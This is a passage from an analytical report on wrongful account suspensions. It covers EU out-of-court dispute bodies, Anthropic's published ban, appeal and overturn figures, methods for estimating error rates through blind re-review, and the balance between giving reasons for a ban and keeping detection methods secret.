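|---|---|
| Requests to review a suspension | More than 14,000 |
| Within the centre's scope | More than 5,000 |
| Suspensions it could review, because the platform sent the content | Fewer than 150 |
| Suspensions overturned after review | 35% of those reviewed |

The centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms say they can't find it, and others send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases.

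The 35% therefore describes about 3% of the eligible disputes, and the platforms effectively chose which ones. Depending on how many of the other suspensions were wrong, the overall share of wrong suspensions could be anywhere from about 1% to about 98%, and the centre's data can't narrow that range. The reviewed cases were also about whether a post broke a rule, which a reviewer can judge by reading the post, whereas reading Dana's last post can't tell a reviewer whether she is kestrel_9.

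When a platform sends nothing, the centre may find for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 of about 10,300 decisions of all kinds, or 72%. In Maynard's data, 85.5% of the disputes that outside bodies decided went against the platform, and these defaults probably explain much of that figure.

A default win may change nothing, because the decisions aren't binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) report figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok and under 7% at Meta.

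Two of the kinds of misattribution described earlier may not qualify for outside review. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept cases about hacked accounts, impersonation or child abuse material. Hungary's dispute body rejected cases in which platforms had suspended accounts after a hack, because it couldn't identify a separate decision to challenge. Hackers had apparently used Athenia Rodney's account to post child abuse material, so a European in her position would fall outside the Appeals Centre's scope on two grounds.

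Platforms also object to the dispute system. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), written from an industry partnership's working group, argues that the present fees reward quantity over quality. All eleven dispute bodies are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. In the laboratory experiment that helped inspire the system, complainants paid a fee that they got back if they won, and the decisions were binding on the platform. A small refundable fee might well reduce weak complaints, but it would not make a platform send the file.

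The rules are still developing. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, produced by outside researchers, examined five problem areas, including which decisions are eligible, how platforms share information and whether they carry out the decisions. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to fulfil them (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box to explain their case and can attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). But Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the changes do not solve the problem of unjustified account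 bans.

### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic is one of the few AI companies that publish enough data to calculate an overturn rate. For January to June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. The table compares these numbers with those in the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of the same page.

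| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

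Neither the share of bans that reviewers overturned (0.37%) nor the share of appeals that succeeded (10.6%) is the error rate, though the company could cite the first and a critic the second. The 0.37% would be right only if all 11 million people who didn't appeal had deserved their bans and the reviewers had decided every appeal correctly. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and they probably differ from those who didn't. An innocent customer has more reason to appeal than someone who opened 500 accounts to send spam, but may also sign up again or switch to another chatbot.

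If Anthropic restored only accounts that it had banned by mistake, then

wrongful bans = bans overturned / (share of wrongly banned people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Nobody outside the company knows either share, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Wrongly banned people who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
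| 20% | 80% | 262,500 | 2.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.68 million | 15% |

All three rows fit the published figures.

The trend is also hard to interpret. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate, perhaps because of one or two faulty rules that caught many people. Its reviewers may have become better at spotting mistakes or more willing to admit them. Or the company may have started banning many more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. The total isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason.

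Most of these bans were almost certainly not threat-actor attributions. Anthropic can ban people for breaking its usage policy, its terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who say they lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. If Anthropic banned them because of those documents, the reason may be where it offers its service rather than anything they did. Anthropic's study of accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity covered 832. Even if those were only a tenth of such bans in one half-year, the full number would be less than 0.1% of the 11.4 million, so misattributing every one of them would barely change the overall error rate.

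### Checking bans that nobody appealed

A company could estimate its error rate directly by having new reviewers decide a random sample of bans again, including bans that nobody appealed. The reviewers have to be unaware of the first decision, so the company would mix in accounts that it had investigated and cleared. Otherwise the reviewers would know that every account had been banned.

If the reviewers re-examined 2,000 bans and found 60 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 3%, and the true rate would probably be between 2.3% and 3.8%. A 3% error rate across 11.4 million bans would mean about 340,000 people wrongly banned. At an hour per case, re-examining the 2,000 bans would take one person roughly a year, which is little work for a company that handles 398,000 appeals in six months.

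A sample of all bans would include almost none based on threat-actor links, so the company should sample those separately. If there are only a few hundred, it can review them all. It should publish the results for this group on their own, with the counts, because they are the only figures Dana could use to judge how much to trust the decision about her.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter most when wrongful bans are rare. Suppose that 1% of bans are wrong, and that reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones but also mistakenly reject 3% of the correct ones. They will report an error rate of about 3.9%, nearly four times the true one. The company can correct for this if it includes some cases with known answers, such as accounts whose owners confessed, and measures how reviewers do on them:

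true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (3.9% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or about 1%.

A blind review also can't find an error if the file lacks the evidence that would reveal it. If Dana's file contains only the tool's list of similarities, a second reviewer will probably find it as persuasive as the first did. For attributions, the company should tell everyone in the sample in writing what it has claimed about them and ask for a reply before the new reviewer decides. This would also limit the loss of privacy, since a person's reply may settle the matter without anyone reading more of their messages.

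### Reasons and secrecy

Companies have a serious argument for saying little, because an explanation that helps Dana also helps kestrel_9. A criminal with 1,000 accounts could appeal every ban, compare the explanations and change whatever the tool had detected. AI makes the appeals easy to write, and given detailed reasons, it could rework the accounts as it already reworks malware. A notice could also prompt a suspect to destroy evidence before the police arrive.

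A summary that leaves out the method can avoid much of this. Dana needs the claim and the facts behind it, but not the tool's cut-off, the features it weighs or the full list of accounts it searched. The claim is also much less useful to a guilty person than to an innocent one. If Dana is kestrel_9, she learns nothing new about herself from the notice, although it warns her that the site has found the connection. If she isn't, it may be the first time she has heard the name.

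Some facts do reveal the method. If the site says that both accounts used one home connection, a careful criminal will use a different one next time. In such cases, the site could let a security-cleared advocate see the evidence on Dana's behalf. Britain uses such advocates in some terrorism cases, but they generally can't discuss the secret evidence with the person. In A and Others v. United Kingdom (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must still get enough information about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively. Otherwise, an advocate might read that kestrel_9 answered a buyer at 2:15 p.m. on a certain day and see nothing remarkable, because only Dana knows that she was on stage then.

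An independent reviewer could also decide how much to disclose. In 2025, in a case where a company had cited trade secrets in refusing to explain an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. Such a review works only if the company hands over the information, which platforms have seldom done for Appeals Centre Europe, and if the reviewer understands how attribution is done.

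Notice can be delayed if a suspect might destroy evidence. US federal law lets a judge delay notice of a search for up to 30 days, then extend the delay by up to 90 days at a time. A company that has referred Dana to the police could follow the same pattern, with an outsider approving each extension. It couldn't delay notice of a suspension in the EU, because Article 17 requires reasons by the day the restriction begins, unless the restriction follows an official order. Delay can also weaken Dana's appeal, since conference recordings may be deleted and a housemate may forget the evening in question.

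Sometimes a company still can't disclose a clue in any form, and it should then give that clue little weight. The two weeks in which both accounts were silent raised the probability that Dana is kestrel_9 from 73% to 98%. But Dana might know that half the security testers in her field spent those weeks at the same event, which would make the silence almost worthless as evidence. If the site can't ask her about the silence, it should act on the 73% and do no more than hold the account.
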